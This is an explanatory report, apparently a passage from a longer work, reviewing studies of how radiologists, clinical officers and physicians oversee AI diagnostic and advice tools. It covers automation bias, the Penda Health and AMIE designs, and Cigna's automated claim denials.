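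In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies similarly warn that automation bias can weaken a reader's ability to oversee the software. They add that recent studies cast doubt on whether humans and AI will reliably catch each other's errors.

### When radiologists ignore good advice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found the opposite problem in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In an experiment they first reported in 2023, radiologists estimated the probability of findings on chest X-rays, sometimes with the AI's probabilities and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. On average, the history improved their performance, but the AI's probabilities did not.

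The researchers found that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and wrongly treated it as independent of what they had seen themselves.

To illustrate the second mistake, suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. This raises the odds to 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. The AI gives a positive result, which is also four times as common in patients with pneumonia. If the shadow and the AI's result were independent evidence, she should multiply the odds by four again, giving 16 to 9, or 64%. But if the AI's result was based on the same shadow, it adds little, and the probability might be nearer 40%.

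If the AI has picked up something she couldn't see, the correct probability is 64%, but a radiologist who gives the AI too little weight might only double the odds and stop at 47%. To combine the two opinions well, she needs to know how accurate the AI is and how far its evidence overlaps with her own, and she can't learn either from the score on her screen.

Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists, who between them read the X-rays of 324 patients. It converted each probability into a yes or no, using a 50% cutoff, and compared the answer with the opinion of five experts. Accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. With 15 judgements per X-ray, that is about one extra correct judgement for every 13 X-rays. This small gain doesn't really contradict the original result, because a radiologist's probabilities can change a lot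 without crossing the cutoff.

Average results hide differences in how much AI helps individual radiologists, and it's hard to predict who will benefit. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024), Yu and colleagues studied 140 radiologists from the same experiment and found that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who would gain. Weaker readers did not consistently gain more than stronger ones. AI errors had a clearer effect, making radiologists' own judgements worse.

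Martin finds a pattern in who gains from AI when he also considers *calibration*, which here means how well a radiologist's confidence matches her accuracy. If a well-calibrated radiologist is 90% sure on average, she is right about 90% of the time. Better-calibrated radiologists gained more from AI than others with similar accuracy, and weaker readers gained more than others with similar calibration. The benefit of calibration makes sense, because a radiologist who knows when she is likely to be wrong also knows when to take advice.

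A typical difference in calibration between radiologists corresponds to only about half a percentage point of extra accuracy with AI. The link may not be causal, and it was not statistically clear in every subgroup Martin checked. It is too weak to justify using calibration to decide which radiologists may use AI, but a department could reasonably show each radiologist how often she is right when she feels sure.

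### Whether radiologists with AI do better than AI alone

Research on other kinds of decision suggests that a radiologist with AI may do worse than the better of the two would alone, although hospitals often assume otherwise. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than AI and to hurt where AI was better.

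A later study of brain tumours fits this pattern. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues asked eleven radiologists to predict from MRI scans taken without contrast dye whether a tumour would show up after dye was injected. Each radiologist read 100 cases with and without AI. The researchers also tested the reverse, in which the AI revised its prediction after receiving the radiologist's answer and confidence level. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

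| Who made the final prediction | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 69.8% |
| Radiologist who had seen the AI's prediction | 74.3% |
| AI alone | 82.4% |
| AI that had received the radiologist's answer | 84.1% |

AI helped the radiologists, but they would have done even better by copying its answers. When they disagreed with the AI, they were wrong more often than right. The last row suggests that a formula may combine the two opinions better than a radiologist does, although the formula's gain over AI alone is well within the margin of error. The AI also had an unusual advantage, because radiologists don't normally have to guess what a scan with dye would show.

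Combining radiologists with AI can work in more familiar tasks. The review of human–AI interaction describes a study in which 61 readers assessed 360 prostate MRI scans. With AI, their sensitivity for significant cancers rose from 94.3% to 96.8%, and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. A hospital can't tell from general research which result to expect, so it has to measure how well its radiologists, the AI, and the two together perform on the same cases.

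Ruffle and colleagues also found that radiologists agreed with one another more often when they all had AI support. This can weaken double reading, which works partly because two people make different mistakes. If both follow the same AI, they are more likely to miss the same cancer.

### A pulmonary embolism tool in daily use

Experiments last a few hours, and radiologists know that no patient depends on the answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed an AI tool for several years in an American academic health system, where eight sites introduced it between August 2019 and July 2022. The study covers 117,063 CT scans of patients with suspected pulmonary embolism, read by 389 radiologists before and after the change.

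When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with the key image. When it finds nothing, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. But the alert nearly always arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, so the tool served mainly as a second opinion.

For every 1,000 scans in the AI period, the results were roughly as follows.

| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist found no clot |
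|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a clot | 89 | 17 |
| AI found no clot | 16 | 878 |

Radiologists agreed with about 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. This gap is weak evidence about trust, because about nine scans in ten show no clot, so two readers who never saw each other's results would also agree more often about the negative ones. The researchers, however, interpreted the gap as greater willingness to accept a negative result.

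In the first year, radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the clots that the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. Throughout, they diagnosed a clot in 2% to 3% of the scans that the AI had marked as negative.

Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive results, while others accepted nearly all of them. Female radiologists rejected 11.6% on average and male radiologists 18.0%, but years of experience made no clear difference. Some of the extreme figures are probably due to chance, because the quarter of radiologists with the fewest scans had a median of only seven. The AI flags about one scan in ten, so a radiologist in that group might have seen only one positive result.

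Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also measured how often each radiologist hovered the mouse over the image behind an alert. Those who hovered on about a quarter of alerts agreed with the AI most, at 91%. Those who hovered least and those who hovered most both agreed about 81% of the time. The researchers suggest that the radiologists who hovered least relied on their own reading, while those who hovered most examined the AI's evidence and found reasons to reject it. If so, a department can't judge how well radiologists check the AI from the override rate alone.

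It is unclear whether patients benefited. Radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.1% of scans before the tool and 10.3% after, and death rates were roughly unchanged. The average time from order to diagnosis was 3.6 hours before and 3.7 after, while the number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled. The researchers see this as a possible gain in productivity, but staffing also changed, and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%.

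### What the repeat scans show

A second scan might show whether the radiologist or the AI was right when they disagreed. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 had a second scan within 30 days.

| First scan | Both found a clot on the second | Neither did | Only the radiologist did | Only the AI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 14.6% | 54.2% | 31.2% | 0% |
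| Only the AI found a clot | 30.8% | 65.4% | 3.8% | 0% |

In the top row, over half of the clots that radiologists had diagnosed against the AI's advice were absent from the second scan, according to both the radiologist and the AI. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or blood thinners may have worked, since patients diagnosed with a clot normally receive treatment.

The bottom row is just as hard to interpret. In 30.8% of these patients, the radiologist rejected the AI's finding on the first scan, but both the radiologist and the AI saw a clot on the second. The radiologist could have missed some of these clots the first time, and others could have formed between the scans.

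The groups are also very small. The percentages fit 48 patients in the top row and 26 in the bottom one, so the 30.8% represents eight people. Doctors are also more likely to repeat a scan if the patient is getting worse or the first result was doubtful, so these patients aren't a random sample. The repeat scans show that disagreements often don't last, but we can't use them to work out how many overrides were correct.

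### Learning or deference

The fall in rejections from 30% to 12% could be good news if radiologists saw what happened to patients after an alert and learned that the AI was usually right. It could also be automation bias, if they stopped questioning the alerts. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also mention that hospitals' fear of missed diagnoses and lawsuits may have encouraged radiologists to go along with the AI.

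We can't use the rejection rate to distinguish between these explanations. In an invented example, the AI flags 1,000 scans, of which 880 show a real clot and 120 are false alarms.

| | First year | Second year, if radiologists learned | Second year, if they deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clots wrongly rejected | 190 | 15 | 76 |
| False alarms correctly rejected | 110 | 105 | 44 |
| Total rejected | 300 | 120 | 120 |

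If the radiologists learned, they now accept nearly all the real clots and still catch most of the false alarms. If they deferred, 76 patients without a clot are diagnosed with one, up from 10 in the first year, and may take blood thinners that can cause dangerous bleeding. The hospital sees a 12% rejection rate in both cases.

To tell whether radiologists have learned or are deferring to the AI, a hospital needs to know which flags were right. It could ask specialists to re-read a random sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI's result or the original report. In the example, a sample of 500 flags from each year would contain about 60 false alarms. Radiologists would have rejected 55 of them in the first year. In the second, they would have rejected about 52 if they had learned and about 22 if they had deferred, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

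The hospital should do the same with scans that the AI called negative, since a missed clot can kill. In the American data, radiologists kept finding clots in 2% to 3% of these scans, which suggests that they were still looking. But the median radiologist's rate fell over time, so the average may depend on a minority who still search carefully.

Hospitals can also hide the AI's result for a small random share of scans until the radiologist has recorded an opinion. If her unaided accuracy stays the same but she agrees more often with the AI's errors when she can see its results, she is deferring to it. If her unaided accuracy falls, she may be losing skill, which is a separate problem. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate how AI affects radiologists' skill, using the tool's staggered introduction and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists.

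### Reading first and seeing the AI afterwards

The most obvious way to protect a radiologist's independence is to let her read the image before she sees the AI's findings. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti et al., 2026) gives an example of the error this should prevent. A radiologist worries about faint spikes around a lump, but reports it as probably benign after seeing that the AI gave it a low score. A biopsy later shows cancer. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, which means staying too close to the first piece of information one trusts.

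In MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, radiologists examined the images before seeing the AI's marks but after seeing its risk score, so their readings were not fully independent of the AI.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested the order of reading with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's result agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. Reading first therefore seems to reduce automation bias but also to make radiologists reject more good advice. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the radiologist.

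Recording a provisional answer did not slow the veterinary radiologists, but it could still lose a busy hospital a lot of time, because much of the time AI saves comes from seeing its result early. The radiologists in Ruffle and colleagues' study took 45.6 seconds per case without AI and 30.6 seconds with it. They would lose that saving if they had to reach their own answer first. AI-drafted reports saved 500 hours a year in the earlier example of a hospital with 100,000 X-rays, but a radiologist who has to read the image unaided before opening the draft can save only the typing time.

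A quicker version is to let the radiologist finish her report and alert her only if the AI's findings differ from it. The review of human–AI interaction describes software that does this by comparing the report's text with the AI's findings. The alerts in PRAIM, the large German screening study, worked in much the same way. The radiologist reads unaided, so she can't take reassurance from the AI beforehand, and most cases take no extra time.

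The threshold for an alert has to be strict. If alerts appeared at every disagreement, which occurred on up to 30% of X-rays in LungIMPACT, radiologists would probably learn to dismiss them without looking. PRAIM limited its alerts to the most suspicious 1.5% of mammograms.

### Withholding unreliable results

Software can also estimate how likely each result is to be wrong and show nothing when that likelihood is high. This is called *selective prediction*. It should help most with the errors that radiologists would otherwise copy.

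According to *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), withholding AI results reduces the harm from automation bias overall but increases false negatives (cases of disease that clinicians miss). Clinicians may take a missing result as a sign that nothing is wrong. A hospital could try to prevent this by clearly stating that the AI has no reliable result, rather than leaving the space blank, and then check whether radiologists still miss more disease.

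The time lost depends on how often the software withholds its result. If it did so for a fifth of the X-rays in the example, drafts would save 400 hours instead of 500. The loss would be more than 100 hours if those X-rays were the difficult ones, since they take longest to read.

### Showing probabilities and explanations

Dratsch suggests in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that software should display its confidence level, that hospitals should teach radiologists how it produces its results, and that radiologists should feel accountable for their own decisions. A probability is more useful than the label "normal" alone, but it should be *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how often the disease is present at every level of probability. For example, about one in five patients whose X-rays are given a 20% chance of pneumonia should have it.

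But the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment saw probabilities and still used them poorly. Calibration can also fail when software moves to a new hospital. If pneumonia is half as common there, a patient shown as having a 20% chance of pneumonia may really have about an 11% chance. Reading a probability takes only a moment, but even three seconds per X-ray would add 83 hours a year in the example.

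The evidence on AI explanations is mixed. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) gave radiologists 50 chest X-rays and up to 35 minutes to say which showed a lung lesion. Some saw only the AI's score, and others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced it. Those who saw the heat maps performed better. This is plausible, since a radiologist can discount a high score if the map highlights a pacemaker.

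Other experiments are less encouraging. In the randomised experiment described above, explanations did not protect clinicians from biased AI. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023) gave radiologists different amounts of explanation as they read mammograms, and tried to make them more or less sceptical of AI beforehand. Regardless, they tended to follow both right and wrong suggestions. Heat maps can also be wrong, and some common methods of producing them are poor at locating disease on chest X-rays. A hospital might reasonably include heat maps, but they take time to examine and shouldn't be its main protection against AI errors.

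### Giving AI and radiologists separate tasks

If radiologists combine AI's opinion with their own so badly, it may be better not to ask them to. In *Beyond Assistance* (2025), Rajpurkar and Topol argue for dividing the work instead. Software might gather the patient's history before the radiologist interprets the scan, or draft the report afterward. It might also handle some cases entirely and leave the rest to her. Agarwal and colleagues, who worked with Rajpurkar on the experiment, reach a similar conclusion. Unless radiologists can correct their mistakes in using AI, the best arrangement sends each case to either a radiologist or AI, and rarely to both.

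*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the same experiment to test a more flexible division of work. The program assigned each X-ray to AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with AI. The scores below measure how close the final probability was to the truth, where 1 is perfect.

| Finding | AI alone | Radiologist with AI | Chosen for each X-ray |
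|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.697 | 0.771 | 0.795 |
| Abnormality of the heart or central chest | 0.768 | 0.743 | 0.768 |

A radiologist with AI did much better than AI alone on cloudy areas, which is evidence against a general rule of keeping them apart. For the heart and central chest, adding the radiologist made the result worse. When the researchers added a small charge for a radiologist's time, the program still sent 54% of X-rays to radiologists for cloudy areas, but only 1.5% for the heart and central chest. The test used only 65 X-rays, so the exact figures may not be reliable. Still, they suggest that a hospital should decide how to divide the work between radiologists and AI separately for each finding.

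Unlike the other remedies, giving AI and radiologists separate tasks can save time, because radiologists skip some readings entirely. But this remedy avoids automation bias in the cases AI handles alone by having no radiologist check them.

Letting AI clear some women also changes the cases that radiologists see. In the UCLA study, AI could have cleared 5,820 of 10,000 women, including four with cancer. One in 75 of the remaining 4,180 would have cancer, compared with one in 167 of all 10,000. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the concern that radiologists may unconsciously recall more or fewer women when cancer becomes more common in the cases they read. A programme therefore can't assume that radiologists' sensitivity and specificity will stay the same.

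### Test cases and minimum reading times

A radiologist who checks only the low-risk mammograms has the opposite problem, because cancer almost never appears in them and it's hard to keep searching for something so rare. With four cancers among 5,820 women, she would see one in about every 1,455 mammograms, or one in about 50 hours of reading at the Swedish pace of 29 an hour.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe measured this effect in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of an American screening service. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

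A hospital could similarly use hidden test cases, by adding old scans with known diagnoses and attaching wrong AI results. This would measure how many AI errors a radiologist catches, which fell from 80 to 40 in the opening example. Twenty test cases would usually reveal a drop that large. Distinguishing 80% from 70% would take a few hundred, so a department would have to pool its radiologists' results.

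Test cases might also keep radiologists alert, although the evidence for this is indirect. If one X-ray in 100 were a test, serious findings such as cancer would still be rare, and the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed many cancers at a similarly low frequency. Prompt feedback after each missed test case would probably do more to keep them alert. At two minutes each, reading 1,000 test X-rays a year would take the hospital in the example about 33 hours, plus the time needed to prepare them and keep test reports out of real patients' records.

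Minimum reading times are a cruder safeguard. *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024) shows why hospitals might want them. Researchers asked doctors about AI that checks X-rays of feeding tubes, which are dangerous if they end up in a lung instead of the stomach. Some worried that they would become "lazy" and might never open the X-ray if the AI's result went straight into the patient's notes. One suggested that the software fill in the notes only after the doctor had opened the image.

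That rule takes a few seconds to follow and prevents the worst failure. A minimum reading time goes further by blocking the signature until the image has been on screen for, say, 30 seconds. If a quarter of the 100,000 X-rays would otherwise take only 15 seconds, radiologists would spend another 104 hours a year on them, mostly on easy images. A radiologist can also meet the minimum by leaving an image open while she answers a message. Reading times are probably more useful as a warning. If a radiologist who normally spends a minute on each X-ray the AI has cleared starts signing them after ten seconds, her department should find out whether she is still catching the AI's mistakes.

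## Supervising AI advice on diagnosis, treatment and insurance coverage

A radiologist who doubts an AI mark on a mammogram can look at the marked spot and decide in seconds. Checking written AI advice takes a family doctor more work. The advice might suggest two possible diagnoses, a blood test and a change of tablets, so she has to review the patient's history, consider what else could explain the symptoms and remember which drugs shouldn't be taken together. As Sánchez points out, this takes much the same reasoning as reaching a conclusion without the AI.

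The doctor may also not learn for weeks, if ever, whether the AI's advice was right. Most coughs clear up whether or not she treated them correctly, and a patient who gets worse may go to a different clinic. A hospital therefore has few quick ways to tell a careful check of AI advice from a careless one.

This advice usually comes from a *large language model*, a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions and hold a conversation. Several of the trials below used OpenAI's GPT-4, which is less capable than newer models.

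### Physicians with and without a language model

The best-known trial is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh and colleagues (2024). Fifty physicians worked through up to six difficult written cases. All had their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Experts then scored their reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

| | Median score |
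|---|---|
| Physicians with usual sources | 74% |
| Physicians with usual sources and GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

Using GPT-4 made little difference to the physicians' scores, although GPT-4 alone scored much higher than they did. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, since the confidence interval for the difference between the two groups of physicians runs from 4 points worse with GPT-4 to 8 points better. The size of GPT-4's own lead is also uncertain. It was 16 points after statistical adjustment, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30.

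Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have asked GPT-4 poor questions, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. They didn't test these explanations. The last two are plausible because the radiologists in the previous section also gave AI too little weight.

GPT-4's score of 92% on written cases is weak evidence that it could work without a physician, because someone had already gathered the relevant facts and put them in order. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that such tests leave out the hardest part of seeing a patient, which is deciding what to ask and when to stop. Real patients may be frightened, describe their symptoms badly or fail to mention the most important one.

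Later trials tested other tasks and other ways of using a language model. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians, half of them with GPT-4, on choosing a patient's next steps rather than a diagnosis. These choices often have no single right answer, so experts first had to agree on how to score the five cases. *From Tool to Teammate* describes an attempt to fix the problem that Goh and colleagues had found. It used a custom version of GPT-4 with instructions for working through a diagnosis with clinicians, so that they didn't have to invent their own prompts.

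### When the advice is wrong

A better way of working with AI might help physicians use good advice, but physicians also have to recognise bad advice. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half received a language model's normal suggestions for six written cases. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. Although the physicians could choose whether to consult the suggestions, those given the faulty ones reasoned less accurately.

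The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. But a hospital can't rely on a course alone to protect its patients from AI errors.

In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to AI or to a human expert. Telling physicians to be suspicious of machines may therefore not address the problem, since they have trouble rejecting confident advice from any source.

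### AI that checks the clinician's decision

Having the clinician decide first can reduce this danger. Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, does this with a tool called AI Consult. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree.

An early version of the tool gave advice only when the clinical officer clicked a button. Officers used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored good advice. Penda then rebuilt it to run in the background, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe:

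1. The clinical officer examines the patient and types notes into the electronic record as usual.
2. When she leaves an important field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the record system sends what she has written so far to a language model.
3. The model compares it with Kenyan guidelines and Penda's own rules, and replies in about three seconds.
4. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which she can open or ignore.
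5. A red alert fills a pop-up window that she must acknowledge before continuing. She can then change her decision or keep it.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinical officer had often explained her plan to the patient, and changing it was embarrassing. Penda also had to adjust the threshold for a red alert, because early versions required far more detail about patients' histories than a busy clinic could record.

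In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer named Njeri credits the tool with helping her catch signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda had randomly chosen half of its clinical officers to see the alerts. For the other half, the tool ran silently, so the researchers could count the alerts those officers would have received. Independent physicians then read the notes from 5,666 visits and marked the errors. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who saw the alerts.

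These percentages imply that, with the alerts, the share of visits in which reviewers found a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%. When the tool's last rating of the treatment was a green tick, the reviewers still found an error in a third of visits. The reviewers may have been strict, and two reviewers of the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance. But a clinical officer who takes the green tick as proof that the treatment is right will often be mistaken.

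OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study, helped write it and selected the reviewers. The reviewers saw only the notes, and the tool prompted officers to write longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care.

### Getting clinicians to act on alerts

The alerts had little effect in the first weeks, when 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinical officer could see it. Penda's managers checked some of these alerts, found most were sound and began coaching the officers. They also showed each officer how often her visits ended with a red alert unresolved, compared with her colleagues' visits. The rate fell to 20% among officers who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

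An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the early weeks, after the tool issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Alerts did not always appear on the screen then, so the officer may never have seen them. In the other group, a young adult with chest pain died after alerts that the tool kept hidden for the study. Korom and colleagues judge that following the alerts might have prevented both deaths.

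These cases are a good reason to press clinicians to take alerts seriously, but an officer could keep her red rate low just by agreeing with every alert. Penda could reduce this risk by having experts review a sample of refused alerts and counting only the unjustified refusals against her.

The officers may also have learned from the tool. Among those who saw its alerts, the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%, with no such fall in the other group. The number of treatment errors fell too, which suggests that the officers had not simply learned to write what the software would accept.

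### Whether patients did better

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a larger test of the same tool in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it, followed their patients for two weeks, and analysed the results for 9,347 of them. Experts decided which patients' treatment had failed.

Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment changed the direction of the result, probably because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic provided 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% in the other. The trial therefore can't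 show whether the tool prevents treatment failures.

A failure rate of 2% leaves little room for improvement. By the usual sample-size formula, reliably detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take nearly 11,000 patients in each group, more than twice as many as the trial had. The tool may also correct many errors that would not have harmed anyone within two weeks, such as an unnecessary antibiotic. Patients are little help in spotting these errors. In the earlier study, those who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones.

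Experts again rated the notes higher when officers had the tool. The trial's publicity, NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), presents better decisions as the main result on the basis of those ratings. But when the researchers compared the groups' actual decisions in two areas, prescribing antibiotics and diagnosing high blood pressure, the officers with the tool did no better.

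Agweyu and colleagues also asked experts to assess 1,000 pieces of advice behind red alerts.

| Experts' view of the advice | Share |
|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Neutral | 4.0% |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |

Clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts considered the officers' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases, which is hard to explain unless the experts often counted following only part of good advice as a mistake. For this tool, the more common problem seems to be that clinicians ignore too much good advice.

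*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* describes a study in sixteen Kenyan clinics where the AI gave harmful advice in 7.8% of visits, most often about drugs. Clinicians fully or partly adopted that advice 59% of the time, or in about 46 of every 1,000 visits. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients, but that rate of harmful advice would be unacceptable if the AI treated patients without a clinician.

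The two Penda studies also found different effects on visit length. In the first, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At that rate, clinical officers spent about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error they avoided. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. The language model cost four US cents per patient, so a clinic's main expense in using the tool may be staff time, which each clinic should measure for itself.

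### AI that sees the patient first

AI Consult improves care at best, but it doesn't reduce the number of patients a clinician has to see. To save her time, the AI has to do part of the consultation. Google has tested a design of this kind with AMIE, its experimental system for medical conversations. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe how it works:

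1. AMIE interviews the patient by text message about symptoms, past illnesses and medicines.
2. A second program checks each message before the patient sees it and removes any diagnosis or personal medical advice.
3. AMIE summarises what it has learned and asks the patient to correct it.
4. It then drafts a medical note, a list of possible diagnoses, a plan and a message to the patient.
5. Later, a physician reads the draft alongside the full conversation and edits whatever she disagrees with. She either sends the message or arranges to speak to the patient.

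This is cheaper than live supervision because the physician doesn't have to be available during the interview. Vedadi and colleagues mention a French company, Alan, whose chatbot answers patients directly while a general practitioner rates each reply within 15 minutes. Patients get help faster this way, but they may read a mistake before the doctor does.

Vedadi and colleagues tested AMIE on 60 cases played by actors. For comparison, 20 early-career physicians and 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same rules. More experienced physicians reviewed all the drafts without knowing who had written them.

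AMIE's most likely diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the other group. The human interviewers were at a disadvantage because physicians normally discuss diagnosis and treatment during a consultation and had not been trained to avoid it. AMIE also asked about more of the warning signs, though it missed about a third of them.

Reviewing AMIE's work took physicians about 40% less time than a full consultation by text. This comparison is approximate because it uses times from an earlier study. At that rate, if a consultation took 20 minutes, a physician would still need about 12 minutes to review AMIE's work.

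The benefit patients would get from those twelve minutes is less clear. The physicians approved 93.3% of AMIE's messages, sometimes after editing them. Their edits improved the diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. The physicians did correct details that AMIE had got wrong, and sometimes added an urgent test or referral. The independent raters who judged the edits may also have wanted different things from a note. Still, they considered the physician's final decision appropriate in only half of AMIE's cases.

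In interviews afterwards, some physicians complained that they had too few ways to contact the patient or arrange more urgent care. A physician who suspects AMIE has missed something often needs to ask one more question. If her only choices are to approve a message or start another consultation, she may approve a message she has doubts about.

### AMIE in a real clinic

AMIE has since spoken to real patients, but under much closer supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic. A physician watched each conversation live by video and could stop it. Unlike in the earlier study, AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses at the end of the chat. The physician then corrected any errors, and a different clinician saw the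 patient as usual.

The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation, but with only 100 patients, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Raters who didn't know which plans came from AMIE judged AMIE's plans about as safe as the clinicians' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective.

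The clinic also excluded emergencies, pregnancy, mental health problems and anyone with more than one main complaint, so the cases were easier than average. Two clinicians dealt with each patient in addition to AMIE, so the study can't show that delayed review is safe or that it saves time. But it suggests that a trial of delayed review with real patients would be a reasonable next step.

| | AI Consult | AMIE with delayed review |
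|---|---|---|
| Who sees the case first | Clinician | AI |
| What the clinician checks | Alerts about her own decision | A complete draft and the conversation behind it |
| Clinician's time | 3.4 minutes more per visit in one study, no longer in the other | About 40% less than a full consultation by text |
| Effect on errors | 13% fewer treatment errors in the notes, no clear effect on treatment failure | Better diagnoses than human interviewers, but the physician's edits rarely improved them |
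| Tested on | Thousands of real patients | 60 cases played by actors |

The choice between these designs depends on what a hospital lacks. AI Consult suits clinics that have enough staff but want fewer mistakes, and the clinician forms an opinion before the AI can influence it. Delayed review suits a service with long waits, but the physician first learns about the patient from the AI's account, so she can't easily notice what the AI failed to ask.

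### Denying claims in 1.2 seconds

Insurance companies also use software to prepare decisions that a doctor then signs. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the insurer Cigna met that requirement with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis".

Cigna's PxDx software compares each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that the insurer accepts for each diagnosis. If a claim doesn't match the list, the software marks it for denial and a doctor signs the denial. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials at a time took ten seconds. Former employees said that the doctors did not open the patients'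 files.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these denials for a $350 blood test. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it. Cigna wrote to him that the test was not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no previous record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer finally read his records and decided that Cigna should pay.

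Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screening, and that a denial affected only payment because the patient had already received the care. In a statement read on OPB, an Oregon public broadcaster, it added that automation gave its doctors more time for complex cases. After a congressional committee began asking questions, Cigna told ProPublica that it welcomed the chance to explain the process to regulators.

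If an insurer has decided not to cover a certain test for a certain condition, a doctor who opens the file may have nothing to add, so there is a reasonable argument for denying some claims automatically. Alan Muney, who led the team that developed PxDx, says that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors, and that everyone benefits when insurers refuse to pay for unnecessary care. But Cigna's letter denying van Terheyden's test had a doctor's signature and described the test as medically unnecessary, which presented the denial as a judgement about a patient rather than the automatic result of a list.

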